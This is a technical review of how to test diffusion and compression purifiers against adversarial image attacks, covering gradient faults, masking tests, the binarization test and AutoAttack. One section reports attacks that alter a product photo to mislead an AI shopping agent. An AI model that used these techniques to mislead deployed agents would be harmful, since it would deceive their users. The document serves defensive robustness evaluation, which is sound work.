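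The diffusion network's weights stay fixed during an attack and only its outputs change with the input, although the theorem describes the attacker as changing the network's parameters. The theorem also sets no minimum on how far an attacker can shift those outputs within the distance limit. The same equation holds for a purifier that ignores its input, where the gradient is zero and every attack fails. The theorem explains how an attack on DiffPure can work, but only experiments can show how often it does.

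### The gradient errors in earlier code

Kassis and colleagues attribute much of the apparent robustness to faulty gradients. They identify four faults in earlier code, in addition to the use of too few draws, and measured each of the four on a single CIFAR-10 image.

| Fault | Size of the error relative to the correct gradient |
|---|---|
| The backward pass uses slightly different time values because of rounding | Over 90% from 30 denoising steps, 100% at 100 steps |
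| The backward pass uses different numerical routines on the graphics card | 0.007% |
| The gradient omits the paths through the guidance in GDMP | More than 10,000 times the correct gradient |
| DiffHammer's code applies gradients for long denoising steps to images from shorter ones | About 100% |

The guidance fault affects purifiers that compare the partly denoised image with the input at every step. The input therefore affects the output through each comparison as well as through the initial noising. Guidance uses the gradient of the comparison, so an exact attack needs second derivatives, which standard software discards by default. Guidance may also use random numbers, which an attacker must then reuse on the backward pass.

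*MimicDiffusion*, another purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that omits the guidance paths has no gradient at all. Its published accuracy under attack was 92.7 percent with one classifier. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients and reduced this to 25.8 percent under a majority vote of 128 purifications. Majority voting is the more lenient rule for the defence, so a fall this large is strong evidence that the original attack was broken.

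The evidence of a fault in Liu and colleagues' work is weaker. Kassis and colleagues report lowering DiffPure's accuracy from Liu and colleagues' 62.1 percent to 48.1 percent, using one purification. But in Liu and colleagues' main results, 62.1 percent is the score for a version of DiffPure with extra adversarial training. Plain DiffPure scored 56.0 percent in the same table and 48.9 percent under Liu and colleagues' strongest attack, which is only 0.8 percentage points above Kassis and colleagues' result.

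### DiffBreak's results under two scoring rules

For the main comparison, Kassis and colleagues attacked 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, again with WideResNet-70-16. They ran AutoAttack for 100 steps with ten draws and repeated DiffAttack and DiffHammer with their corrected gradients. Under the "any failure" criterion, an image counts as broken if any of ten purifications fails, and they applied this test at every attack step.

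| Attack | DiffPure, any failure | DiffPure, majority of ten | GDMP, any failure | GDMP, majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% (one purification) | 91.0% | 91.8% (one purification) | 92.2% |
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Standard, full gradients | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.6% | 39.5% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| DiffHammer | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

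All three attacks with full gradients left DiffPure with 17.19 percent accuracy or less when one misclassification across repeated purifications counted as a failure. Kassis and colleagues compare this with a clean accuracy of 89.1 percent, which comes from a single purification. Clean accuracy under the stricter rule is probably much lower, since Wang and colleagues measured 76.6 percent for ten tries with a similar setup. With 76.6 percent as the baseline, the attack lowers accuracy by about 59 points instead of 72.

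The attack also stops at its first success, so an image can go through up to 1,000 purifications. In a separate test, Kassis and colleagues purified only the final image, 20 times, and counted the defence as beaten if any of the 20 results was misclassified. DiffPure kept 35.2 percent accuracy with the same classifier. The attack in this test ran for 20 steps instead of 100, so the extra tries may not explain the whole difference.

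Majority voting recovers part of the lost accuracy. DiffPure's score under the standard attack rises from 17.2 percent to 39.5 percent with ten votes and 47.7 percent with 128. GDMP reaches 32.8 percent with 128 votes. Early stopping can make these scores too low as well. If the defence mislabels an image 30 percent of the time, a round of ten votes has a 4.7 percent chance of containing six or more errors. Over 100 separate rounds, this is almost certain to happen at least once, although the defence would usually label the image correctly.

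More tries did not always find more failures. When a single failure on an image counted against the defence, DiffPure survived on 44 of the 256 images with ten purifications per step and on 45 with 128. The surviving images must fail very rarely under this attack, because thousands of draws produced no errors.

Kassis and colleagues also defeated the majority vote with an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 3.1 percent with 128 votes. The attack replaces the L∞ limit with a limit on a learned measure of visual similarity, so the result cannot refute a claim about L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

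### Whether specialised attacks do worse

Kassis and colleagues claim that DiffAttack and DiffHammer are no better than a standard attack once the gradients are correct, and can even be worse. The CIFAR-10 results support this claim only in part. When any failure counts, the specialised attacks do better in three of the four comparisons. Under majority vote, DiffHammer does clearly worse than the standard attack on GDMP, and the other differences are small. On ImageNet, the standard attack was stronger under majority vote, reducing accuracy to 32.8 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for DiffAttack.

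Kassis and colleagues dismiss the differences in the any-failure scores as random variation and rely on the majority scores. But DiffHammer's lead on DiffPure, 10.2 against 17.2 percent, is about 2.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The standard attack's lead on ImageNet is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is inconsistent to accept one lead as evidence and dismiss the other.

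DiffHammer's design could explain its mixed results more simply. The attack concentrates on runs that one perturbation can fool and abandons the rest. This does little harm when one failure is enough to defeat the defence, but the attack can fail against a majority vote if the chosen runs are a minority. An evaluation should therefore optimise the attack for the scoring rule it will use.

The two papers' results for DiffHammer also differ for reasons other than gradients. Its ten-try score on DiffPure was 22.7 percent in the original paper and 10.2 percent in *DiffBreak*, but the studies used different images and purifier settings. *DiffBreak* also swaps two of the original PGD scores, listing 36.9 percent for DiffPure and 31.1 percent for GDMP.

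### Attacks that know the random numbers

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, remove the randomness from the test by fixing every noise value in the purifier. They attack the resulting deterministic system with PGD and test the attacked image with the same noise. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 100 steps of noise, accuracy under this attack was 23.7 percent. With fresh noise at test time, it was 71.9 percent under PGD with one draw and 59.3 percent under PGD with EOT.

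With purification, the classifier labelled 23.7 percent of images correctly against an attacker who knew the noise in advance. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has almost no accuracy under such an attack, so purification adds about 24 percentage points. Accuracy on clean images was 85.8 percent. The 23.7 percent figure does not apply to a purifier that uses fresh noise, because the attacker cannot tailor a perturbation to noise that has not been drawn yet.

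Liu and Wei attribute the remaining robustness to compression. With the noise fixed, purification shrank a cloud of slightly altered copies of an image from an average L2 radius of 1.00 to 0.24, which leaves the attacker less room to cross a class boundary. Fresh noise instead spread the purified copies of a single image to a radius of 3.28. Purified images were also further from the clean originals than the attacked images were, so the purifier does not work by restoring the original.

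The best perturbation varies greatly with the noise. Perturbations made for two noise settings had an average correlation of 0.08. An EOT perturbation had a correlation of 0.17 with the one made for a particular setting. Liu and Wei therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, which optimises against the average of many systems and is then tested on one of them.

Liu and colleagues independently ran the same kind of test, and also tried giving the attacker only part of the noise. When the attacker knew only the noise added at the start, a purifier with random denoising kept much of its robustness, but one with deterministic denoising lost almost all of it. The purifier with random denoising lost most of its robustness only when the attacker also knew the random numbers used during denoising.

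### Whether randomness is part of the defence

Liu and Wei classify robustness that disappears when the noise is fixed as gradient masking, and count only the rest as genuine. Liu and colleagues agree that randomness provides most of the protection, but treat it as a part of the defence that designers can strengthen. Wang and colleagues, like Kassis and colleagues, stress that randomness also helps an attacker who can try repeatedly.

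A small example shows why they can all point to real effects. Suppose a purifier has three equally likely noise settings. A different perturbation fools each one, and no perturbation fools two. The same defence then has four scores:

| Test | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|
| The attacker knows the noise | 0% |
| One purification with fresh noise | 67% |
| Any failure within ten purifications | 2% |
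| Majority of 51 purifications | 99% |

A better gradient could not lower the 67 percent, because no perturbation fools more than a third of the settings. The gap between the first two scores is therefore not due to gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the attack fails to find them. The defence helps when the system gives the attacker only one try or takes a vote, but it is almost worthless against repeated tries.

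For a real purifier, the gap may have both causes. Knowing the noise can only help an attacker, so true robust accuracy with fixed noise is a lower bound on true robust accuracy with one fresh purification. The measured 23.7 percent does not establish that bound, because PGD may have missed some errors even with the noise fixed. The upper bound comes from the best attack on fresh noise. Attacks stronger than Liu and Wei's EOT test leave DiffPure with about 46 percent robust accuracy on one purification, so some of the 36-point gap was a failure of the attack, though the purifiers are not identical.

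The low correlation between perturbations does not show how much of the remaining gap is real. It could mean that no perturbation fools most noise settings, or that EOT has not found one. DiffHammer's ten-point improvement over PGD on DiffPure's average score suggests that averaging had missed some shared weaknesses. But Li and colleagues gained nothing by doubling their draws from 20 to 40, so sampling error in the average probably explains little of the remaining gap.

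The same uncertainty applies to Liu and colleagues' proposal to insert extra random steps into the denoising, which raised accuracy under adaptive attacks and slightly lowered clean accuracy. They expect the extra noise to make EOT's estimate less accurate for a given number of draws, and the best perturbations for different draws less alike. Only the second effect removes shared adversarial examples. An evaluator can separate the two effects by increasing the number of draws until the attack stops improving, then comparing the purifiers.

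## Tests for gradient masking

Knowing more about a defence cannot make an attacker do worse, and neither can being allowed to change the image more. If an evaluation's results break either rule, at least one of its attacks has failed, and gradient masking is a common reason. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs and warn that the list may be incomplete.

Each sign comes from comparing attacks with each other, so the tests can't detect masking when all the attacks miss the same errors. Suppose a purifier's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is 20 percent, but its measured accuracy there is 94 percent under random noise, 80 under attacks on the classifier alone, 75 under FGSM and 60 under PGD. Under PGD, accuracy falls to 35 percent at 16/255 and to zero at 128/255. These results show no sign of masking, yet PGD overstates robust accuracy at 8/255 by 40 points, and masking could account for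 much of that gap.

### Weak attacks that beat strong ones

PGD should succeed on at least as many images as FGSM, because PGD searches a set of images that includes the one FGSM produces. If FGSM succeeds on more, PGD has probably stopped at a local maximum of the loss that FGSM's single full-size step jumped over.

When comparing FGSM and PGD on a purifier, the evaluator has to use the same gradient method and the same number of noise draws for both attacks, and score their final images on fresh purifications. PGD doing worse than FGSM is a sign of masking, but a badly chosen step size can also cause it. If the gradient is equally useless to both attacks, both fail and the sign does not appear.

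White-box attacks should also beat black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge. *Keep It Real* reports a clear violation in tests of purifiers that compress and decompress an image. One of them, Hyperprior, is a neural network trained for image compression. Followed by a ResNet-50 classifier, it had 78.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and PGD at 8/255 with gradients through the compression did not lower that. PGD on the classifier alone lowered it to 27.2 percent, and BPDA with the identity lowered it to 3.2 percent. Thermometer encoding had shown the same sign of gradient masking.

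The easiest black-box attack on a purifier is to attack the classifier alone and submit the resulting images. However, many purifiers remove most of these perturbations, so a white-box attack can outperform this one and still be weak. A search that queries the complete defence, such as NES, provides a better comparison, but it needs many purifications and may itself be too weak to reveal gradient masking.

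Random sampling should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more points within the distance limit. At the speed Kassis and colleagues measured for DiffPure, this takes almost six hours per image, so an evaluator can practically run this test on only a few images that survived the main attack.

If a random search finds no adversarial examples, that is weak evidence of robustness, because random noise rarely fools even an undefended classifier. If the purifier is random, the successes a search does find may be due to chance. A purifier that fails on an unaltered image once in a thousand runs will fail about 100 times in 100,000. The evaluator therefore has to purify each apparent success repeatedly with fresh noise and compare its failure rate with that of the original image.

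### Larger and unlimited distances

Every image within 8/255 of the original is also within 16/255, so a larger limit cannot raise robust accuracy and should normally lower it. To test this, the evaluator attacks the same images at several limits and adjusts the step size to each. Starting each attack from the result at the previous limit ensures that it keeps earlier successes.

Hyperprior failed this test too. After 400 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 78.9 percent at 4/255 and 77.8 percent at 16/255. *Keep It Real* then replaced the gradient through the compression with a random vector, and accuracy at 16/255 was 76.6 percent. The real gradient was no more useful to the attack than a random one. This control takes little extra work and can be used with any purifier.

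With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can submit an image of a different class, so accuracy should fall to zero. A limit of 128/255 is enough for the test, because it lets the attacker turn every photograph into the same uniform grey image. The system's answer to that image cannot depend on the original photograph, so it will be right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. An attack at 128/255 that leaves accuracy above 10 percent is therefore less effective than replacing every photograph with the grey image.

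Success at a large limit is much weaker evidence that an attack works at a small one, because a rough gradient may be enough when the attacker can change the image a lot. *Keep It Real* argues that if a defence fails at large limits, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be real, but its own results show that this inference can be weak. Ten steps of PGD succeeded at 16/255 against CRDR, another compression network, lowering accuracy from 62.0 to 13.9 percent. At 4/255, accuracy was 36.1 percent after ten steps but only 19.2 percent after 400.

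### Two purifiers for AI agents

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a study from November 2026, applied the test to an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page with five products and picks the requested one. The attacker may alter only the photograph of one wrong product. One purifier, DC-4, adds more noise where the agent's vision model attends most, and denoises in four steps. The other, G@0.2, adds the same amount of noise everywhere and denoises in two steps. The attack used exact gradients with checkpointing and averaged two noise draws per step.

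| Limit | DC-4 | G@0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

The study's criterion was that accuracy should not rise with the perturbation limit. DC-4's accuracy rose by 5 points between 16/255 and 24/255, but the check covered only ten pages, so the rise amounts to half a page. With so few pages, the true rate behind the 30 percent figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent.

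The grey-square argument, which would make accuracies of 30 and 35 percent at 128/255 alarming for an image classifier, does not apply to this task. Making the wrong product's photograph grey gives the agent no reason to choose it, and the right product is still on the page. The attacker could do better by blending the photograph half and half with a picture of the requested product, a change that also fits within 128/255. Nobody has measured how often the agent would still choose correctly, but an evaluator could do so by pasting in the blend without any further attack. A good attack should lower accuracy below that level.

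A separate check on 20 pages extended the attack from 60 to 180 steps and added a restart. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 97.5 to 95 percent, but G@0.2's fell from 95 to 80 percent, so 60 steps were too few. Using eight noise draws instead of two then made almost no difference. The study's main result for G@0.2, 50.8 percent on 60 pages at 64/255, came from the 60-step attack and is probably too high. That result uses the worst of several perturbations for each page, which may be why it is so much lower than the figures in the 20-page check. The study treats its results under adaptive attack as upper bounds on robust accuracy.

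### Checking the gradient with finite differences

A direct way to test a gradient is to see whether it predicts how the loss changes. For a small number h and a direction v,

(L(x + h·v) − L(x − h·v)) / (2h) ≈ gradient · v.

Computing the left side takes only two forward runs of the defence. If the purifier is random, both runs must use the same random numbers, or the difference in noise will swamp the effect of h.

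The three-step purifier from the checkpointing example shows what happens when the two runs use different noise. Its exact derivative at a starting value of 1 is 0.396. Starting from 1.01 and 0.99 with that example's noise gives outputs of 0.7527 and 0.7448, and their difference divided by 0.02 is 0.396, which matches the exact derivative. If the second run instead draws noise values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0, its output is 0.7832 and the estimate becomes −1.52, which has the wrong sign.

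For a real purifier, the check runs as follows:

1. Fix the seed, purify one image twice and confirm that the outputs match.
2. Compute the gradient with the attack's own code and the same seed.
3. Take v as the sign of the gradient, then try several random directions. The sign gives a strong signal, but it can miss parts that the code has left out of the gradient altogether.
4. Compare the two sides for several values of h, preferably in 64-bit precision. If h is too large the loss curves between the two points, and if it is too small rounding errors dominate.
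5. Repeat with other images and seeds.

This check also works on chains too long for ordinary backpropagation, the method Du and colleagues used for comparison. It should expose large faults such as the wrong time values and missing guidance paths that Kassis and colleagues found in earlier code.

A correct gradient can still be useless to an attacker. If a purifier rounds every colour value, a tiny change usually has no effect, so both sides of the equation are zero and the check passes. Repeating the check with h as large as a real attack step, such as 2/255, shows whether the gradient predicts the change in loss over that distance. BPDA should fail the check because it deliberately uses a different derivative, so the relevant test is whether a step along its gradient raises the loss more than a random step does.

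### Compression purifiers with realistic output

CRDR, the second compression network in *Keep It Real*, has an adjustable level of realism. At a high setting, it fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed the original. The paper examines whether gradient masking explains the high setting's resistance to attack. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy behind CRDR at 8/255.

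| Attack | Steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.0% | 61.7% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 10 | 44.1% | 57.4% |
| BPDA with the identity | 10 | 33.6% | 50.8% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate CRDR | 100 | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| PGD with exact gradients | 10 | 8.6% | 23.9% |
| PGD with gradients from the most useful realism setting | 10 | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| PGD with exact gradients, 5,000 images | 400 | 1.5% | 6.5% |

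*Keep It Real* concludes that realism, not masking, makes these purifiers hard to attack. Attacks with exact gradients did better than black-box attacks and both forms of BPDA, the opposite of the pattern with Hyperprior. The paper also measured how uneven the loss is around attacked images, using its standard deviation, which was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with CRDR at low realism and 0.32 at high realism. CRDR therefore makes the loss much more uneven, but raising the realism does not make it more so.

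The paper acknowledges that CRDR masks gradients to some extent. At the high setting, attacks using gradients from a lower setting worked slightly better than attacks using the purifier's own gradients. The paper also suggests that masking may be stronger at 16/255, where BPDA with the imitation network left 8.0 percent accuracy and PGD with exact gradients left 13.9 percent. But BPDA ran for 100 steps and PGD for ten. In a separate test with 100 steps, exact gradients left only 2.5 percent accuracy, so the number of steps explains the gap better than masking does.

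More attack steps also reduce the benefit of realism. At 8/255, the high setting led by about 16 points after ten steps but by only 5 after 400, and its accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps. Much of the original lead therefore came from stopping the attack too early.

An experiment that used 50 consecutive rounds of JPEG compression as the defence suggests a useful check. PGD through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.9 percent, but PGD through a single round, tested on the full defence, left it at 7.1 percent. If an attack through a shortened version of the purifier works better than one through the full version, the full gradient is masked.

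The second experiment trained a network to imitate a diffusion purifier. At 8/255, the network's gradients did not lower accuracy. At 64/255, they reduced accuracy to 12 percent, while random noise reduced it to 27 percent. *Keep It Real* concluded that the gradients carried no usable signal. But with 100 images, a gap of 15 points is about 2.7 standard errors, so they probably did carry some.

### Six automatic indicators

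In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned checks of this kind into six measurements that software can make while an attack runs. They designed the measurements for gradient attacks in general, and a random purifier complicates most of them.

| Indicator | Condition | Complication with a random purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | A wrong gradient that is not zero passes |
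| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10 percent on average at 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Fresh noise can cause this by itself, so the seed has to be fixed |
| Silent success | The attack found a misclassified image but returned a different one | The success may have been one unlucky purification |
| Incomplete optimisation | In the last ten steps, the best loss so far improved by at least 1 percent of its total change | A lucky draw can look like progress |
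| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute but not the real defence | One purification may not give the typical answer |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no distance limit | A chance error can hide the failure |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on ten images before the attack, and the next three afterwards. If the attack still fails, the evaluator checks the last indicator on ten images. Each indicator has a remedy, such as BPDA for unavailable gradients, EOT for unstable predictions or more steps for incomplete optimisation.

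An attack can find an adversarial image but return a later one that fails. This is called silent success, and it can be fixed by returning the best image found. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, did not do this. If the purifier is random, the returned image still has to be tested on fresh purifications before it counts as a success.

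The instability measure can also be misleading when the classifier is confident, because it divides by the loss at the starting image, which can then be close to zero. If the loss is 0.001 there and 0.0015 nearby, the measure gives a change of 50 percent, even though the difference is negligible.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven published defences, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation had at least one positive indicator, and correcting the attacks lowered accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent. The accuracy of one defence, a group of networks that vote, fell from 48 percent to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of ten. A defence that relied on JPEG compression fell from 74 percent to about 1 percent. Its original attack had targeted the network without the compression, and 78 percent of the images showed transfer failure. No indicator was positive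 for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one that kept 48 percent accuracy.

Pintor and colleagues then attacked six additional robust image classifiers with APGD. All six showed unconstrained attack failure, five of them on two to five of the ten images and the sixth on all ten. They called all these evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image without having missed any adversarial example within 8/255 of it. All six classifiers use some form of adversarial training, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes adversarial training and its variants as the only methods that had held up over time. The indicator shows that an attack has a weakness, but not how far the reported accuracy would fall if that weakness were fixed.

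Pintor and colleagues themselves warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is positive.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues object that such indicators are passive, since they only watch for known kinds of failure. Their alternative, the binarization test, changes the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds it. For each test image:

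1. Draw 999 random images from inside the distance limit and one from its edge, at a corner of the permitted L∞ box.
2. Run all of them, together with the original, through every layer of the classifier except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the 999 inner images in one class and the edge image in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
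4. Move the boundary between the two classes close to the edge image, which makes the target smaller.
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier. It succeeds if it finds any permitted image in the second class.
6. Try a few hundred random images as well. If these often succeed, the test is too easy.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95 percent of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images to apply the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11 defences.

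The remaining two were new cases. In one, the original attack found the planted example only 4 percent of the time. The attack's code had let some of the network's internal statistics change while it ran. Correcting this and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised the success rate on planted examples to 100 percent and lowered the defence's accuracy from 60 percent to at most 1 percent. The other defence used a detector that the original attack did not account for. A new attack that accounted for the detector lowered the defence's accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

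Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the first, the attack moved images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected an existing mistake. The planted problem has no existing mistakes, so the test could not reveal this flaw. In the second, random images succeeded more than 75 percent of the time, so passing was weak evidence that the attack was strong. The test can also be too strict, since the stronger attacks that later broke four of the defences still failed it.

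On a purifier, the attack must work through both the purifier and the classifier, so the images in step 2 must go through the purifier first. For DiffPure, 1,000 purifications take about three and a half minutes at the speed Kassis and colleagues measured, which is practical for a small sample. Randomness is a more serious problem, because a last layer that separates the images for one set of noise values may not do so for the next. The simplest solution is to fix the seed, which guarantees that the planted example exists. This tests the gradient through the purifier, but not whether the attack works when the noise changes.

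A purifier may also remove the difference between the inner images and the edge image, so that no last layer can separate them. If this happens for most test images, a pass on the others gives little information about these. Zimmermann and colleagues add that the test may be impossible to adapt to classifiers that compare likelihoods under generative models, such as analysis by synthesis. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, they run the test twice. In one run the detector accepts the planted example, and in the other the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one of the two runs.

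### An audit of the Robust Manifold Defense

Published tables sometimes contain enough information to raise the question of masking without settling it. *The Robust Manifold Defense* presents an MNIST classifier that works without a purifier. Ilyas and colleagues trained it in stages:

1. They started with ordinary adversarial training against 40 steps of PGD at an L2 limit of 1.5.
2. They searched the latent space of a VAE for 50 pairs of similar images to which the classifier gave different answers, and took one small training step to bring the answers closer together.
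3. They ran adversarial training for five more passes through the data.
4. They repeated the second and third stages about ten times, and used separate validation images to choose the version with the highest accuracy under attack.

The table compares the result with ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, a well-known variant. All three classifiers were trained with a limit of 1.5.

| PGD attack | Adversarial training | TRADES | Ilyas and colleagues |
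|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| Limit 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| Limit 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| Limit 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

With 40 steps, raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 lets the attack succeed on another 2,229 of the 10,000 test images against TRADES and 1,384 against ordinary adversarial training, but only 105 against the new classifier. The small increase for the new classifier resembles a sign of gradient masking, in which a larger limit does not help the attacker.

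The training method gives two further reasons to suspect gradient masking. First, choosing the version with the highest accuracy under attack favours classifiers on which the attack fails, whether they are robust or merely hard to attack. Second, the training step on latent pairs rewards the classifier for giving both members of a pair similar outputs. On CelebA, a variant of this training made the classifier less confident near the boundary but left many pairs with different labels. If something similar happened on MNIST, the loss could have become flatter while errors remained within the attack's limits.

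But a robust classifier could produce the same numbers. Suppose that for 95 percent of the digits, the nearest misclassified image is between 2.6 and 3.5 away. Accuracy would then hardly change as the limit rose from 1.5 to 2.5, but would collapse soon afterwards. Results at only two limits can't distinguish this case from masking. Nor can a comparison with the other two classifiers, because a better training method may well increase the distance to the nearest misclassified image.

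In the rows with 100 steps, the new classifier's accuracy is at most 0.05 points lower than with fewer steps, which shows that PGD had stopped making progress. This does little to rule out gradient masking, because PGD stops where the loss is flat as well as at a true maximum.

The table contains only white-box PGD. Athalye and colleagues note that the original work on adversarial training, on which this classifier builds, had run all the tests for their five signs. The same tests would be quick here, because there is no purifier to slow them down:

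- Attack at several limits between 2.5 and 14. At 14, the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey image, since changing 784 pixels by 0.5 each gives an L2 distance of √(784 × 0.25) = 14. Accuracy can then be no higher than the share of the most common digit, about 11 percent.
- Submit images that fool the other two classifiers at a limit of 2.5, and run a black-box search that uses only the predicted labels.
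- Move each digit in a straight line towards its nearest neighbours from other classes, and check whether the label changes within 2.5. This needs no gradient.
- Run the binarization test, adapted to an L2 limit, with the same PGD settings as in the table.

If the attacks without gradients found many errors that PGD had missed, the classifier's gradients would be masked. If they found few, and accuracy fell steeply at slightly larger limits, the robustness would be more credible. People would also have to check that the digits still belonged to their original classes at those larger limits.

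## Deciding that an attack was strong enough, and reporting it

An evaluation can show no sign of gradient masking and still stop too early. Nobody can prove that an attack is the strongest possible, so in practice an evaluator doubles the number of steps, restarts and noise draws in turn, tries another loss and another kind of attack, and stops when none of these changes lowers accuracy by more than chance would.

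A subset of images is enough for this check, provided both attacks use the same ones. Suppose on 200 images the stronger attack breaks 9 that the original missed and misses 7 that the original broke. The net gain is one percentage point, and most of the 16 changes are probably noise. If the counts had been 20 and 2, the original attack would have been too weak.

### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

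A convergence plot shows accuracy, and preferably the loss, against the number of attack steps. The curve should be flat well before the attack ends. With a random purifier, the curve also fluctuates, so the evaluator has to choose how to summarise it. For its attack on a diffusion purifier, *Keep It Real* reports an average accuracy of 28.1 percent over steps 50 to 100 and a minimum of 21.9 percent. The average best describes a system that purifies each image once. With so few images, the lowest of about 50 noisy accuracy measurements falls several points below the average even when the attack has stopped improving.

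These percentages also have an unusual denominator. *Keep It Real* multiplies the 28.1 percent by the purifier's clean accuracy of 70.7 percent to get 19.9 percent, so the 28.1 percent apparently counts only images that the system classified correctly before the attack. Readers need to know each paper's denominator before comparing results.

The step size has to suit the distance limit. Twenty steps of 0.1/255 can move a pixel by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255 limit. Du and colleagues used PGD with 100 steps of 2/255, which can cross the whole permitted range in eight steps and leave more than 90 for refinement. Very large steps tend to jump between opposite edges of the range. APGD avoids some of the work of tuning the step size by starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls.

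Restarts help when the result depends on where the attack begins. If one run finds an adversarial example for an image 30 percent of the time, ten independent runs find at least one 97 percent of the time. A plot of accuracy against the number of restarts shows whether further runs are worthwhile.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, can fail when the classifier is very confident. Suppose the true class scores 20 and the next two classes score 5 and 0. The classifier gives the other classes a combined probability of about 3 in 10 million, so the gradient is tiny. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every label unchanged but makes the gradient zero at 32-bit precision. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is minus the true class's lead divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. It is −15/20 = −0.75 before the multiplication and −150/200 = −0.75 after it, so the attack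 still has a usable gradient.

With a random purifier, the loss should also match how the system combines its runs, whether by averaging the classifier's outputs or by majority vote. Suppose the true class leads by 6 on one purification and trails by 1 on two others. The mean lead is 1.33, so averaging gives the right label, but a majority vote gives the wrong one. An attack on the average would continue optimizing this image even though it already fools the majority vote.

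### Scoring each image by its worst result

An attacker needs only one attack that works, and may choose a different one for each image. The main score should therefore be the share of images that are still classified correctly under every attack. Adding weak attacks raises the average accuracy, and accuracy under the best single attack still counts images that only other attacks can break. Du and colleagues report 42.75 percent accuracy under APGD and 41.76 percent under PGD on the same 510 images. They do not report the share classified correctly under both, which is at most 41.76 percent.

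When a defence is random, taking the worst of several results gives the attacker extra tries, which exaggerates the success rate. Selecting the attack on one set of runs and scoring it on another removes this bias. For example, the evaluator could purify each candidate image 50 times, keep the one on which the defence fails most often, and measure the defence's failure rate on that image over 50 fresh purifications. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* takes the worst of three perturbations for each web page and scores them on fresh noise. The fresh noise prevents the attack from reusing lucky draws, but if the worst is chosen after scoring, the attacker still gets three tries.

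### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a DLR loss that aims at particular wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

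Each attack in AutoAttack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the final score already reflects the worst result for each image. This made AutoAttack a useful common standard for ordinary deterministic classifiers.

The version for random defences runs APGD with the cross-entropy loss and with an untargeted DLR loss, and averages each gradient over 20 noise draws. It omits FAB and Square Attack. Without Square Attack, it has no attack that can succeed when the gradients are useless, so the evaluator has to add one. Noise can also make APGD's step-size rule shorten the steps too soon, because a lucky draw may give a loss that later steps cannot exceed.

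Recent evaluations often combine AutoAttack with PGD. *AMRM-Pure* tests its purifier using PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws but, for fairness, uses AutoAttack to compare it with adversarial training. However, the same suite can be strong against one defence and weak against another, so identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison. It would be fairer to run both attacks on both defences and use the worst result for each image.

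### Why a defence needs its own attack

AutoAttack's designers could not anticipate every future defence. A new defence may mask its gradients in a new way, reject inputs, or contain a component that an attacker can bypass. To build an adaptive attack, an evaluator first identifies which part of the defence has to work for the robustness claim to be true, then chooses a loss and a search method to defeat that part.

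Even evaluations described as adaptive have often been too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, although their designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so reusing the attack that broke an earlier defence is only a starting point. A similar study in 2017 broke ten detection methods, and another in 2022 found that all nine test-time defences it examined were weaker than reported.

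### Attacks written by AI agents

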